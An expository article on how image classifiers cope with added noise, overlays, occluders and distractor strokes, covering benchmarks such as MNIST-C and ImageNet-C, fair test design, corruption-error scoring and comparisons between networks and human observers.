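# Robustness of image classifiers to added noise, overlays and distractor strokes

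## Image classifiers and what can be added to a picture

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as the digits 0 to 9 or a thousand kinds of object. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples. They make few mistakes on clean pictures that resemble those examples, but often make many more when someone adds noise, a pattern or a few lines, even if people can still recognise what the picture shows.

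Mu and Gilmer (2019), in *MNIST-C*, drew a zigzag at a random angle across each of 10,000 handwritten digits and tested a small network trained on clean ones. The network misread fewer than one in a hundred of the clean digits, but about one in twelve with the zigzag. A dotted line across the same digits raised the error rate only to about one in fifty. Mu and Gilmer looked through the network's mistakes on these and thirteen other alterations, and judged that a person could easily read most of the digits it got wrong.

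### From pixels to class scores

An image classifier takes a picture as a grid of numbers. A 28 by 28 pixel grey image of a digit has 784 numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and a colour photograph has three numbers per pixel. The classifier is a function f that maps the grid x to one score per class, and it predicts the class with the highest score. It computes these scores in layers, and the numbers each layer passes to the next are called its features. Early features describe small local patterns such as edges, while late ones depend on most of the picture.

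Most layers in a convolutional network consist of filters, which are small grids of weights, often 3 by 3, that slide across the picture. At each position, the network multiplies each value under the filter by the matching weight and adds up the products, plus a constant. For example, a filter with −1 down its left column, 0 in the middle and +1 down the right gives 3 at a sharp vertical edge from black to white and 0 on any flat area, so its outputs form a map of such edges. The output is the same whether the edge belongs to a digit or to a line drawn over it.

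A pooling layer shrinks these maps. The common 2-by-2 max pooling keeps the largest value in each block of four, which halves the height and width and makes the exact position of an edge matter less. Pooling also widens the area that later filters cover. *Recurrent Convolutional Neural Networks* (Spoerer, McClure and Kriegeskorte, 2017) includes a small digit classifier with two layers of 3-by-3 filters and one pooling step between them. Each value in its second filter layer depends on an 8-by-8-pixel patch of the image.

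Normalisation layers subtract a mean from the features and divide by a standard deviation, which keeps training stable. Batch normalisation, the usual kind in convolutional networks, normally reuses the means and standard deviations from the training pictures, and these may no longer match when noise changes the typical size of the features. Layer normalisation computes them separately for each picture.

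*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) describes a vision transformer that uses no convolution filters. It cuts the picture into square patches, for instance 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels from a picture 224 pixels wide and high. A learned linear map turns each patch into a list of numbers, and the network adds a code for the patch's position. Each attention layer then updates every list with a weighted average over all the lists, using weights computed from the lists themselves. Opposite corners of the picture can therefore affect each other from the first layer, whereas a convolutional network needs many layers to connect them. One extra list that belongs to no patch, the classification token, gathers the information used to compute the class scores. Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words, usually contain a transformer of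 this kind.

### Training pictures, test pictures and distribution shift

Research on this subject often uses two datasets, MNIST and ImageNet. MNIST has 60,000 handwritten digits for training and 10,000 for testing, each scaled to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels and centred in a frame of 28 by 28. ImageNet is a collection of photographs from the web. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the part used as the standard benchmark, which has 1,281,167 photographs for training, 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for testing. Each photograph has one of 1,000 labels, 120 of which are dog breeds.

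A test score predicts future performance best when the future pictures come from the same source as the test pictures. Distribution shift is a mismatch between the pictures a model learned from and those it is later used on. MNIST was created to fix such a mismatch. Yadav and Bottou (2019) recount in *Cold Case* that some 2,000 Census Bureau employees wrote the training digits in the older NIST collection, while 500 high school students wrote the test digits, which were much harder to read. The makers of MNIST put digits from both groups in both the training and test sets. Even very small shifts can matter. Because of a rounding error, MNIST digits sit on average half a pixel off centre, and networks trained on properly centred digits do substantially worse on the standard test.

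Adding noise or lines to test images creates a distribution shift that the experimenter controls. The underlying pictures and their labels stay the same, so any extra errors come from the addition.

### What can be added

A perturbation is anything added to a picture that does not change the correct label for a human viewer. In the formulas below, x is the clean picture, x' is the altered one, and the arithmetic is pixel by pixel.

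| Perturbation | Altered picture x' | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Additive random noise | clip(x + e) | e is a random number drawn separately for each pixel; clip cuts the result back to the range 0 to 1 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 0 or 1 with probability p/2 each, otherwise x | p is the chance that a pixel loses its value |
| Overlay | (1 − a)x + a·m | m is the pattern, a its opacity from 0 to 1 |
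| Occluder | (1 − M)x + M·s | M is a mask, 1 where the object lies and 0 elsewhere; s is the object's own brightness |
| Distractor stroke | as for the occluder | M is a line or line fragment that resembles the target's strokes |
| Flanker | as for the occluder | M is 0 on the target and immediately around it |

The usual choice for e is Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ, which sets the severity. *RECAP* (2026), a study of vision-language models, uses values of σ up to 0.2, at which the noise is obvious but the object is still recognisable. On the black background of an MNIST digit, clipping removes the negative values of e and keeps the positive ones, so the background brightens by about 0.4σ on average, or 0.08 at σ = 0.2. Spoerer and colleagues added noise with standard deviations of 1 and 2 after rescaling every pixel by its own mean and spread over the training set,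 so their noise at σ = 1 is not equivalent to σ = 1 on raw pixels.

In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) attribute Gaussian noise to low light, impulse noise (the colour version of salt-and-pepper noise) to bit errors, and shot noise to light arriving in discrete particles. Shot noise grows with brightness, so it leaves a perfectly black pixel black.

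An overlay with opacity a adds the edges of its own pattern and multiplies every brightness difference in the original by 1 − a, so at 50% opacity the target keeps half its contrast. In *Seeing Through the Mask*, Jabary, Kuzhagaliyev and colleagues (2024) laid circles, diamonds, squares and a knit pattern over photographs to imitate hCaptcha, a service that tries to tell people from bots. Someone who knows the pattern m and its opacity can recover the original pixel x from the overlaid pixel x', apart from rounding, by computing x = (x' − a·m)/(1 − a). *WDNet* (2020), a paper on watermark removal, starts from this inversion. The inversion fails at a = 1, where it divides by zero, because the mark has replaced the pixel and the overlay has become an occluder.

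Occluders differ in what they put in place of the parts they hide. *RECAP* replaces randomly chosen patches with flat grey, which removes parts of the target and adds little besides the patch borders. Spoerer and colleagues scattered 10, 30 or 50 fragments of other digits over the target. This "digit debris" is both an occluder and a source of distractor strokes, because it hides parts of the target and adds strokes from the wrong digits. A network that only counts curves and corners can therefore get the wrong total.

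A stroke's colour determines whether it hides part of the image. MNIST digits are white on black, so a white line changes only background pixels and leaves the digit intact. A black line erases the parts of the digit it crosses without changing the background.

Flankers are distractors placed beside the target without covering it. Researchers on human vision use the term "crowding" for a loss of recognition caused by flankers. *Deformable Classifiers* (2017) places a digit on either side of the one to be read, then crops the image so that parts of the neighbours remain visible. *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses mathematics problems in which the original diagram is unchanged and the distractors appear on a blank strip added to its right. In *Back to the Question* (2026), Huynh, Cohen and colleagues gave three open vision-language models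 entire distractor pictures alongside the relevant one. Accuracy fell even when the models correctly identified which picture the question was about.

### Hard cases

A short stroke drawn leftwards from the top of a 1 turns it into a 7. The stroke then doesn't count as a perturbation, because the correct label has changed, and a network that still answers 1 is wrong. If the same stroke is drawn slightly away from the digit, it is only a stray mark and the correct label is still 1. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) turned an MNIST 3 into a 5 by altering just 20 pixels. They model the human reader as a function that labels each picture with a class, or as "garbage" if nobody can read it. In practice, they asked a panel of people and required more than 70% of them to agree on a new label.

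Their results show that even a small change isn't necessarily harmless. When they edited digits by hand, changing each pixel by up to 0.4, people changed their reading in 88% of cases. Only human readers can settle whether an addition is a perturbation, and there is often little evidence about this. Mu and Gilmer relied on their own inspection. Jabary and colleagues write that a detailed human evaluation of their patterns remains to be done, so their claim that people can still solve the most opaque ones is an assumption.

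A watermark is an overlay if it is translucent and covers much of the picture, and an occluder if it is a small opaque logo. Whether it changes the correct label depends on the task. *Disrupting Model Training with Adversarial Shortcuts* (2021) blends a handwritten 0 into every training photograph of an airplane, and a different digit into the photographs of each other class. The photograph still shows an airplane, but a network can learn to read only the digit, and it then performs poorly when the digit is missing or wrong. Blending the same 0 into an MNIST 4 may leave no single correct label.

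Rain on a lens only partly fits the formulas. Hendrycks and Dietterich simulate it as "spatter", along with mud, which is an ordinary occluder. A real raindrop is partly transparent, but it also bends light and so shifts parts of the picture, which blending cannot reproduce. Mu and Gilmer's "stripe" doesn't fit any row of the table either. It swaps black and white within a vertical band, so the pixels there change drastically but can all be recovered.

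A line fragment separated from a digit by a clear gap is a distractor stroke by its shape and a flanker by its position. A line that touches the digit adds junctions to it and can join two of its ends, while a gap leaves the outline intact. The gap may make less difference inside a network. Spoerer and colleagues' small digit classifier uses 8-by-8 patches, so a fragment three pixels from the digit still falls within the same patch as part of the digit.

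### Blind and searched perturbations

Mu and Gilmer placed their zigzags at random. *Adversarial Doodles* (Nara and Matsui, 2023) instead used a program to search for lines that would cause an error. The program starts with one or three thin black curves at random positions on a photograph and moves them in the direction that lowers the network's score for the correct class. Once the network misclassifies the photograph, the program also starts shrinking the curves. Throughout the search, it distorts them slightly at random so that an inexact copy drawn by hand might also work. One search produced three small circles on a helicopter, which ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, then labelled an airplane. Circles drawn by hand on other helicopter photographs had the same effect.

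A perturbation is blind if it is chosen without using the model, and searched if it is optimised until the model makes a mistake. For blind perturbations, Hendrycks and Dietterich measure average-case robustness as the probability that f(c(x)) = y, where y is the correct label, averaged over a set C of alterations c. For searched perturbations, worst-case robustness is the share of pictures x for which f(x + d) = y for every change d within a size limit b. The same mark can be blind or searched, depending on how it is applied. *Adv-watermark* (2020) uses ordinary university logos and searches only for the position and transparency that make the model fail.

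Robustness to alterations found by searching for a network's errors and robustness to alterations made without such a search need to be measured separately. Finding one curve that makes a classifier fail gives little information about how often a random curve would do so. Three networks trained against searched noise made more than twice as many errors as a plain network on Mu and Gilmer's alterations, which were made without a search.

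Many published tests fall between the two. Jabary and colleagues tuned the density and opacity of their patterns on one model, then applied the patterns unchanged to others. Mu and Gilmer placed their zigzags blindly, but they picked their 15 alterations from a pool of 31 after seeing how convolutional networks failed, and set each severity at a level that degraded performance. Because such alterations are already known to cause errors, an average over them probably overstates the harm from a line drawn at random by someone who had never tested a network.

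## How to build a fair test

To avoid that bias, the maker of a test has to choose the perturbations before seeing how the competing models do on them. The test maker first chooses the types of perturbation and their severities, then checks that people can still recognize what the pictures show, keeps some types out of training, and scores the models on each type as well as on average. The usual template is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich built from the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet. They altered every photograph in 15 ways at five severities, which gives 3.75 million test pictures.

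Three of the 15 types are noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse), four are blur (defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom), four are simulated weather (snow, frost, fog and brightness), and four are digital (contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression). Types with a random element vary from picture to picture, so each photograph gets a different fog pattern, for example.

### Choosing the types

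The corruption types in a test should match what the classifier will meet in use. ImageNet-C is of little help to someone worried about stray pen lines, because none of its 15 corruption types adds lines. Its closest type to a patterned overlay is frost, which blends a picture of ice over the photograph. Its blur and pixelation types remove detail rather than adding anything to the image.

A long list of corruption types can also be less varied than it looks. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, note that no objective criterion shows whether a benchmark covers many independent types. They say that two types overlap when networks that resist one also tend to resist the other. An average over overlapping types counts the same strength several times. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026)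 describes benchmarks like ImageNet-C as effective stress tests but criticizes them for grouping corruptions by convenience of design and ignoring how an image forms.

A simulated effect may also be a poor stand-in for the real one. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested this on networks that label every pixel of a street scene. They scored each network on ordinary street pictures altered with ImageNet-C's 15 corruption types, and on real photographs taken at night and in fog, rain and snow. Across networks, the average score over the simulated types had a correlation of 0.76 with the real score. Simulated snow predicted performance in real snow well (0.87). Simulated fog predicted performance in real fog poorly (0.35), and less well than simulated frost did (0.68). Brightness changes hardly predicted performance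 at night (0.27).

So the average held up better than most of the individual types, and a type's name is no evidence that it behaves like the real condition it is named after. These correlations also cover only how the networks rank, not how many errors real fog would cause. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) avoids the problem, at greater expense, by changing the physical light and the camera's settings instead of editing finished pictures.

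### Setting the severities

Testing at five preset strengths can leave large gaps. In *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) used a standard image-quality score to rate how much each altered picture had visibly changed, from 0 (untouched) to 1 (nothing left to see). For the nine ImageNet-C corruption types they checked, the five severities covered between 33% of that range (motion blur and glass blur) and 59% (brightness). ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise had almost nothing below 0.5, so mild noise went nearly untested. Two networks that tied on that noise test scored differently when Shen and colleagues tested the whole range.

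One method draws severities at random, fits a smooth curve of accuracy against visual change, and takes the area under the curve. A simpler test can get most of the benefit by using more severity levels, from where the addition is barely visible to where people begin to fail.

It's a mistake to set distortion strengths using one of the models under test, as Jabary and colleagues did with their patterns. The tuning ensures that this model loses accuracy, while a model with different weaknesses gets an easier test. If repeating the tuning on another model changes the ranking, that is a sign of this problem. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) took more care. It matched the severities of its new test to ImageNet-C on a plain baseline network, and fixed the procedure before looking at the methods it compared.

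The first version of *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2018) warned that results on pictures of 32 by 32 pixels did not predict robustness on larger ones. One reason is that shrinking a picture can reduce its noise. If a program adds independent noise with standard deviation σ to each pixel and then shrinks the picture by averaging blocks of 2 by 2 pixels, the noise that reaches the network has a standard deviation of only σ/2. A test should therefore state the picture size and whether the noise was added before or after resizing.

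The file format can change a test's result. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved their pictures as lightly compressed JPEG files, so every noisy picture also has some compression damage. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) reports that a network trained on noisy pictures classified 57% of photographs correctly under the strongest Gaussian noise when the program added the noise directly. The same network classified only 10% correctly on the published files with the same noise, although a person can hardly see the difference. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) therefore scores the two versions separately.

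### Checking that people can still read the pictures

Unless people also try to classify the pictures, a tester cannot tell whether the network failed or the picture was one that nobody could classify. Researchers often use weaker evidence, most commonly their own judgement, as with Mu and Gilmer's digits. They know the right answer, may have seen the clean picture, and can look for as long as they like, so they probably overestimate how legible the pictures are.

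Papers that use ImageNet-C test at different severity levels. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out severity 5 because it often hides the object, while *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) uses only severity 5. A 40-point loss in accuracy at that level might come mostly from the network's weakness or mostly from images in which the object is hidden.

Image-quality scores are another substitute, but they can miss a change in the correct label because they measure how much of the original image survives. For example, a short stroke that turns a 1 into a 7 would barely change such a score.

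A third option is to retrain a network on the altered pictures and see whether it can learn to classify them. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, did this for a benchmark of six artificial distortions, one of which redraws the photograph as short vertical line segments. Retraining raised a network's accuracy on that distortion from 51% to 94%, while the best human observer reached 55%. The pictures still held information about the class, but apparently not in a form that people could use. Li and colleagues suspect that the retrained network relied on different cues from those people use.

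Comparing a model with people takes more care than checking legibility, because both must do the same task. Few people can name 120 breeds of dog, so studies use coarse categories. Shen and colleagues used 16, as did Li and colleagues, following a design that Geirhos and colleagues used in 2018. Observers must pick one of the 16 even when unsure, so random guessing gives 6.25% accuracy. Researchers must also convert the network's thousand scores to the same categories. Li and colleagues average the probabilities within each category, since summing them would favour categories that contain many classes.

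The viewing conditions differed a lot between the two studies.

| | Shen and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Observers | 7,718, online | 19, in a laboratory |
| Viewing time | 0.2 seconds, with a noise pattern shown between pictures | 2.5 seconds, then 2 seconds to answer |
| Judgements of altered pictures | about 70,000 | 11,400 |
| Pictures | 14 alterations, mostly noise, blur and colour changes | 6 artificial distortions |
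| Result | no network matched people's accuracy over the whole range | the best networks matched or beat the best observers |

Showing people a picture briefly and then showing noise limits how long their brains can process it, which makes the comparison fairer to a network that processes the picture once. But people outperformed the networks in the study that gave them less time, so viewing time can't explain why the two results disagree. The choice of alterations and networks probably explains more of the disagreement.

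Any claim about "human level" should include the number of observers. In the laboratory study, each person saw 600 pictures from two of the six distortions, which leaves about six people per distortion and 380 judgements at each severity. Near 50% accuracy, the margin of error is roughly five percentage points either way, before counting differences between people. The best of about six students is also a modest standard for a "best human observer".

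Test conditions can create or remove a difference in results. In *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) repeated an object recognition experiment under more equal conditions and no longer found the gap between people and machines that earlier work had reported.

### Keeping test types out of training

Testing a network on perturbations it saw in training shows only that it can learn them. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the 15 perturbation types in their test, and ask researchers who do so to disclose it. They supply four extra types for tuning models: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and changes in colour saturation.

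Leaving the exact test types out of training isn't enough to make a test fair, as Mintun and colleagues showed with motion blur. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, using various kinds of data augmentation (training on altered copies of the pictures), none of which included motion blur. Networks trained on pictures made by overlaying several shifted copies still did much better on motion blur than a plain network, since the overlaid copies look like a blur. Networks trained with colour changes did no better than the plain network.

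To measure how similar two alterations are, Mintun and colleagues ran clean and altered pictures through a network and recorded the average change each alteration caused in the last layer of features. Two alterations are close if they change the features in a similar way. The researchers then trained networks with 512 combinations of augmentations. For 12 of the 15 types of test alteration, error tended to be lower when the closest training alteration was nearer to the test alteration, with a rank correlation above 0.6.

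By this standard, the four extra types are too similar to the main 15 to be a real check. Speckle noise, for example, closely resembles three of the main types. *BIRD* (2025) nonetheless trains its teacher networks on the 15 types and uses the four extras as evidence of general robustness. A stricter split holds out a whole family, such as by training on noise and testing on drawn lines.

Even a little leakage of test corruptions into the training data can make a test unfair. When Mintun and colleagues trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, the error on impulse noise stayed low until its share of the mixture was close to zero. This makes models trained on web images harder to test fairly, because noisy and blurred pictures are common on the web. Li and colleagues searched LAION-400M, a huge web collection of captioned pictures, for the names of ImageNet-C's corruption types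 and easily found similar examples.

Comparing networks trained on computer-generated pictures with networks trained on real photographs gives some idea of how much the photographs teach about handling noise. According to *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (2024), SynCLR, which learned from generated pictures, classified 80% of clean photographs correctly but only 43% of those with shot noise. MoCo v3, which learned from real photographs, scored 77% and 57%. The two networks differ in other ways, so noise in the training photographs doesn't explain the whole gap.

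### Scoring and reporting

Let E(f, s, c) be the error rate of classifier f on perturbation type c at severity s, and let b be a fixed baseline classifier. Hendrycks and Dietterich define the corruption error of f on type c as a ratio of sums over the five severities:

CE(f, c) = [E(f, 1, c) + … + E(f, 5, c)] / [E(b, 1, c) + … + E(b, 5, c)]

The baseline is AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012. It misclassifies 43.5% of clean photographs, and its average error across severities ranges from 56.5% for brightness to 92.3% for impulse noise. Dividing a classifier's average error on each corruption type by AlexNet's puts easy and hard types on a common scale. The mean of the 15 ratios, usually quoted as a percentage, is the mean corruption error (mCE).

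Relative corruption error first subtracts the mistakes that each classifier makes on clean pictures:

Relative CE(f, c) = [sum over s of (E(f, s, c) − E(f, clean))] / [sum over s of (E(b, s, c) − E(b, clean))]

The following numbers are invented, with a single severity to keep the sums short.

| Invented classifier | Clean error | Perturbed error | Corruption error | Relative corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
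| Baseline | 20% | 60% | 60/60 = 1 | 40/40 = 1 |
| Model A | 10% | 45% | 45/60 = 0.75 | 35/40 = 0.875 |
| Model B | 25% | 50% | 50/60 = 0.83 | 25/40 = 0.625 |

Model A has the better corruption error because it makes fewer mistakes on perturbed images. Model B has the better relative score because it loses only 25 points to the perturbation, compared with 35 for A. The same happens with real networks. ResNet-50 has a better mean corruption error than the smaller ResNet-18 (76.7% versus 84.7%, lower is better) but a slightly worse relative score (105.0% versus 103.9%).

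ResNet-50 misclassifies about 47% of JPEG-compressed photographs and AlexNet about 61%. But ResNet-50 misclassifies 24% of clean photographs, so compression raises its error rate by about 23 points, compared with about 17 for AlexNet.

The weakness of the relative score is that a classifier that answers "dog" to every image gets a perfect zero, because noise doesn't change its error rate. Corruption error, or simply the error rate, is a better guide for choosing a model to use. The relative score helps to show whether a new model resists perturbations or is just better at recognising photographs in general. Both kinds of score are hard to interpret without the clean error.

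Averages can also hide poor results on a single distortion. Across Li and colleagues' six distortions, a transformer called BEiT-v2-L averaged 47.7%, about the same as the average human observer (47.0%). But on the distortion that scatters circles, squares and stars over the photograph, it scored 11.8%, not far above guessing, while people averaged 34.3%. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* reports that training on adversarial noise improved a network's overall benchmark score, but its accuracy under the most severe contrast change was 55.3%, compared with 85.7% for an ordinary network.

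A fair test should report the score for each type of corruption on its own line, with the worst score next to the mean. Agnihotri and colleagues use the worst score as a separate measure, and on their street scenes it tracked performance in real bad weather slightly better than the mean did.

### What an ImageNet-C score still predicts

Mintun and colleagues also asked whether gains on ImageNet-C carry over to perturbations that look different. They wrote 30 new types, including warps, noises and obscuring patterns, at ten severities each. From these they sampled 100,000 candidate benchmarks, all within one percentage point of ImageNet-C's average error on a plain network, and kept the ten types farthest from ImageNet-C by their feature measure. ImageNet-C-bar, the resulting benchmark, includes checkerboards, sine waves, sparkles and several unusual noises. They tested ResNet-50-type networks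 trained with different augmentations. The figures are average error rates, not divided by a baseline.

| Training | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| AutoAugment (a learned mix of picture edits) | 55.0% | 55.7% |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 49.3% | 56.6% |
| AugMix (blends of altered copies) | 49.2% | 52.4% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% |

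Patch Gaussian and AugMix tie on ImageNet-C, but on the new test, ImageNet-C-bar, Patch Gaussian keeps only about one point of its nine-point gain. The strongest method keeps a little over half of its gain. Every augmentation method that Mintun and colleagues tried did worse on ImageNet-C-bar than on ImageNet-C, but five robust models that don't rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent drop, so the new test isn't simply harder.

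The conclusion depends somewhat on which corruption types are in the test set. Without the checkerboard and one of the noise types, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian perform about as well as standard training. That noise is rather like impulse noise, and Mintun and colleagues concede that their distance measure may be inaccurate for it. Still, broad mixtures of augmentations clearly kept more of their gains than narrow ones.

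ImageNet-C is now a much weaker test of how models trained on web data handle unfamiliar distortions. Li and colleagues found that average accuracy across their models stayed near or above 60% even at the higher severities. Among 40 models with at least 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C, the rankings on ImageNet-C and LAION-C agreed with a Kendall's tau of 0.66, so, ignoring ties, the two tests ranked about one in six pairs of models in opposite order. *SwordBench* found consistent losses across its networks for only two of 19 corruption types, Gaussian and shot noise, and did its detailed testing on those.

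ImageNet-C is still useful when the training images are known. Researchers can use it to compare a network before and after a fix, or to show that a particular model is weak on noise. A good score from a web-trained model is much weaker evidence that the model will cope with unfamiliar distortions, such as an odd pattern or a tangle of drawn lines. LAION-C is a better test of that for now, although its highest severity levels are hard even for people. Li and colleagues ask others not to train on it, except for analysis, because its distortions would then no longer be unfamiliar to the models being tested.

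## How much accuracy random noise costs

In 2018, random noise reduced the accuracy of the leading networks much more than it reduced people's. Networks trained on many more pictures have since caught up with people at moderate noise levels, at least when people get only a glance at each picture. People and networks still fail on different pictures. Strong noise lowers the scores of recent vision-language models by roughly 5 to 13 percentage points.

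### The 2018 comparison

In 2017, Samuel Dodge and Lina Karam compared people with networks on noisy and blurred images and found the networks less robust. Retraining the networks on distorted images helped, but did not bring them to human level.

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues then ran a larger comparison in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018). They degraded photographs in twelve ways and collected 82,880 answers from people in a laboratory. In each trial, the observer saw a photograph for 200 milliseconds, then a noise pattern for another 200, and then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 categories, such as dog, chair or bottle. They compared people with ResNet-152, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet, three well-known convolutional networks trained on ImageNet.

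For the noise experiment, Geirhos and colleagues turned each photograph grey, cut its contrast to 30%, and only then added noise:

x' = clip(0.3x + 0.35 + e)

Every value of the noise e between −w and w is equally likely. The width w sets the severity and took eight values from 0 to 0.9. After the contrast is reduced, black pixels have the value 0.35 and white pixels 0.65, so noise of width 0.35 or less never pushes a pixel outside the range 0 to 1. At width 0.9, clipping changed 44% of the pixels.

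The noise is stronger relative to the picture than w suggests, because the contrast cut leaves black and white only 0.3 apart instead of 1. Uniform noise of width w has a standard deviation of w/√3, which is 0.058 at w = 0.1. Dividing this by 0.3 gives 0.19, so, ignoring clipping, the noise is about as strong as noise with σ = 0.19 on a grey photograph at full contrast. People still named about 75% of the objects correctly at this level.

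The networks' accuracy fell faster than people's as the noise grew. The greyscale conversion and the reduced contrast explain little of this, because networks and people did about equally well on grey photographs and people were only slightly more accurate on low-contrast ones. People had a larger lead under uniform noise.

Only five people took the noise test, and one of them was an author of the study. Each person saw 160 pictures at each noise level, for a total of 800 answers per level. At 75% accuracy, that gives a margin of error of about three percentage points either way, not counting differences between people. People also had a slight advantage because they saw pictures of 256 by 256 pixels, while the networks received only the central 224 by 224, though this was probably not enough to explain the gap.

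The networks' wrong answers were also lopsided. Under strong noise, ResNet-152 answered "bottle" to almost every picture. Geirhos and colleagues measured this with the entropy of the answers:

H = −Σ p(k) log₂ p(k)

where p(k) is the share of answers that fall in category k. Answers spread evenly over 16 categories give 4 bits, and a single repeated answer gives 0. People's answers stayed close to evenly spread, while the networks' entropy fell as the pictures got harder. A network that always answers "bottle" scores 6.25% on a balanced test but 100% on bottles, so a test with too many bottles would make it look robust.

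The networks' confidence was also an unreliable warning. It generally fell as the pictures got worse, but under uniform noise it rose again in all three networks at some of the higher noise levels. A confidence threshold meant to reject noisy pictures would therefore have accepted some of the worst ones.

### Training on one kind of noise

Geirhos and colleagues next gave ResNet-50 one output for each of the 16 categories and trained separate copies from scratch, each on images with one kind of degradation. Each copy was far more accurate than people on the kind of degradation it was trained on. So a standard network can classify images with heavy noise if its training includes that noise.

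Robustness to one type of noise did not carry over to another. Geirhos and colleagues applied salt-and-pepper noise and uniform noise, which look much alike to people, to greyscale images at 30% contrast. The table shows accuracy at an intermediate severity.

| Training pictures | Tested on uniform noise | Tested on salt-and-pepper noise |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise only | above 70% | near chance |
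| Salt-and-pepper noise only | near chance | above 70% |
| Eight kinds of picture, without the noise used in the test | 11 to 14% | 11 to 14% |

The last row is the strongest evidence that training on some kinds of noise did little for others. The network had trained on grey pictures, low-contrast pictures and salt-and-pepper noise, so when it was tested on uniform noise, only the distribution of the random numbers was new. It still scored just 5 to 8 points above chance, probably because each kind of noise activates the network's early filters differently.

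The networks that scored above 70% were trained at the same severity settings used in the test. Geirhos and colleagues also had no human results for salt-and-pepper noise. They relied on informal comparisons to conclude that people would do about as well on it as on uniform noise.

Other networks were trained on uniform noise and one other degradation, half and half. They did better than the networks trained on a single degradation, but they had also trained for twice as long. A network trained for the longer time on uniform noise alone improved too, so the mixing may have contributed little.

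Geirhos and colleagues concluded that training on distorted images could not close the gap between classifiers and people, because nobody can train on every possible distortion. Later results support only part of this conclusion.

### Newer networks catch up

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared 52 networks with 90 new observers, who gave 85,120 answers on 17 sets of altered pictures. The noise test generated noise in the same way and at the same widths as in 2018. Four people took it, and this time they all saw the same pictures, cropped to the size that the networks receive.

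Uniform noise was one of 12 picture sets on which the best networks were more accurate than people. The score is an average over noise widths from 0.03 to 0.35, which correspond to standard deviations of about 0.06 to 0.67 on a full-contrast picture. Geirhos and colleagues left out widths of 0.6 and 0.9 because people got fewer than one in five of those pictures right. The evidence that networks have caught up with people in accuracy covers noise from barely visible to very heavy, but the human scores come from four people who saw each picture for a fifth of a second. Geirhos and colleagues point out that people might do better with more time.

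The size of the training set mattered more than the type of network in scores averaged over all 17 picture sets, not just the noisy ones.

| Network | Training pictures | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | about 1 million | 43.4% |
| ResNet-50 | about 1 million | 55.9% |
| ResNet-50, semi-weakly supervised | 940 million | 67.7% |
| Vision transformer ViT-L | about 1 million | 70.6% |
| ViT-L | 14 million | 73.3% |
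| Noisy Student | 300 million | 82.9% |

The same ResNet-50 design gained about 12 points from a larger training set and a different training method. In a statistical model fitted to all 52 networks, training-set size had a strong effect on accuracy, and using a transformer instead of a convolutional network had no separate effect. ViT-L trained on 14 million pictures already beat the human average, and Noisy Student beat it by a wide margin.

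Training ResNet-50 against searched noise lowered its average accuracy from 54.5% with ordinary training to 50.1% with the strongest searched noise.

SimCLR was an exception to the 2018 finding that training on one kind of noise doesn't help a network with others. It learns from unlabelled pictures, using copies altered by cropping, flipping, colour distortion and Gaussian blur. None of these alterations adds noise, yet SimCLR networks did much better on uniform noise than other networks trained without labels. Ordinary networks trained with labels on the same alterations gained just as much, so the improvement came from the alterations.

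The networks may also have caught up partly because they had already seen noise in training. Li and colleagues used a standard measure of distance in a network's feature space to compare pictures from LAION-400M, the web collection in which they had found noisy pictures, with ImageNet-C and with their own artificial distortions. ImageNet-C was about 40 units from the web pictures, and the artificial distortions were about 70 units away. Geirhos and colleagues thought that CLIP, a network trained to match 400 million web pictures with their captions, had probably seen plenty of grey and low-contrast pictures, which matters because their noise test starts by making every picture grey and low in contrast.

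Shen and colleagues found that no network matched people. This does not directly contradict the laboratory result, because their alterations also included blur and colour changes. Still, *SwordBench* found that noise is among the harder ordinary perturbations.

### Similar scores, different mistakes

A network and a person can have the same accuracy while failing on different pictures. Researchers measure the overlap with error consistency, usually written κ. Let p and q be the two accuracies, and let o be the share of pictures that both get right or both get wrong. If the two made their mistakes independently, they would agree on this share of the pictures:

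e = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

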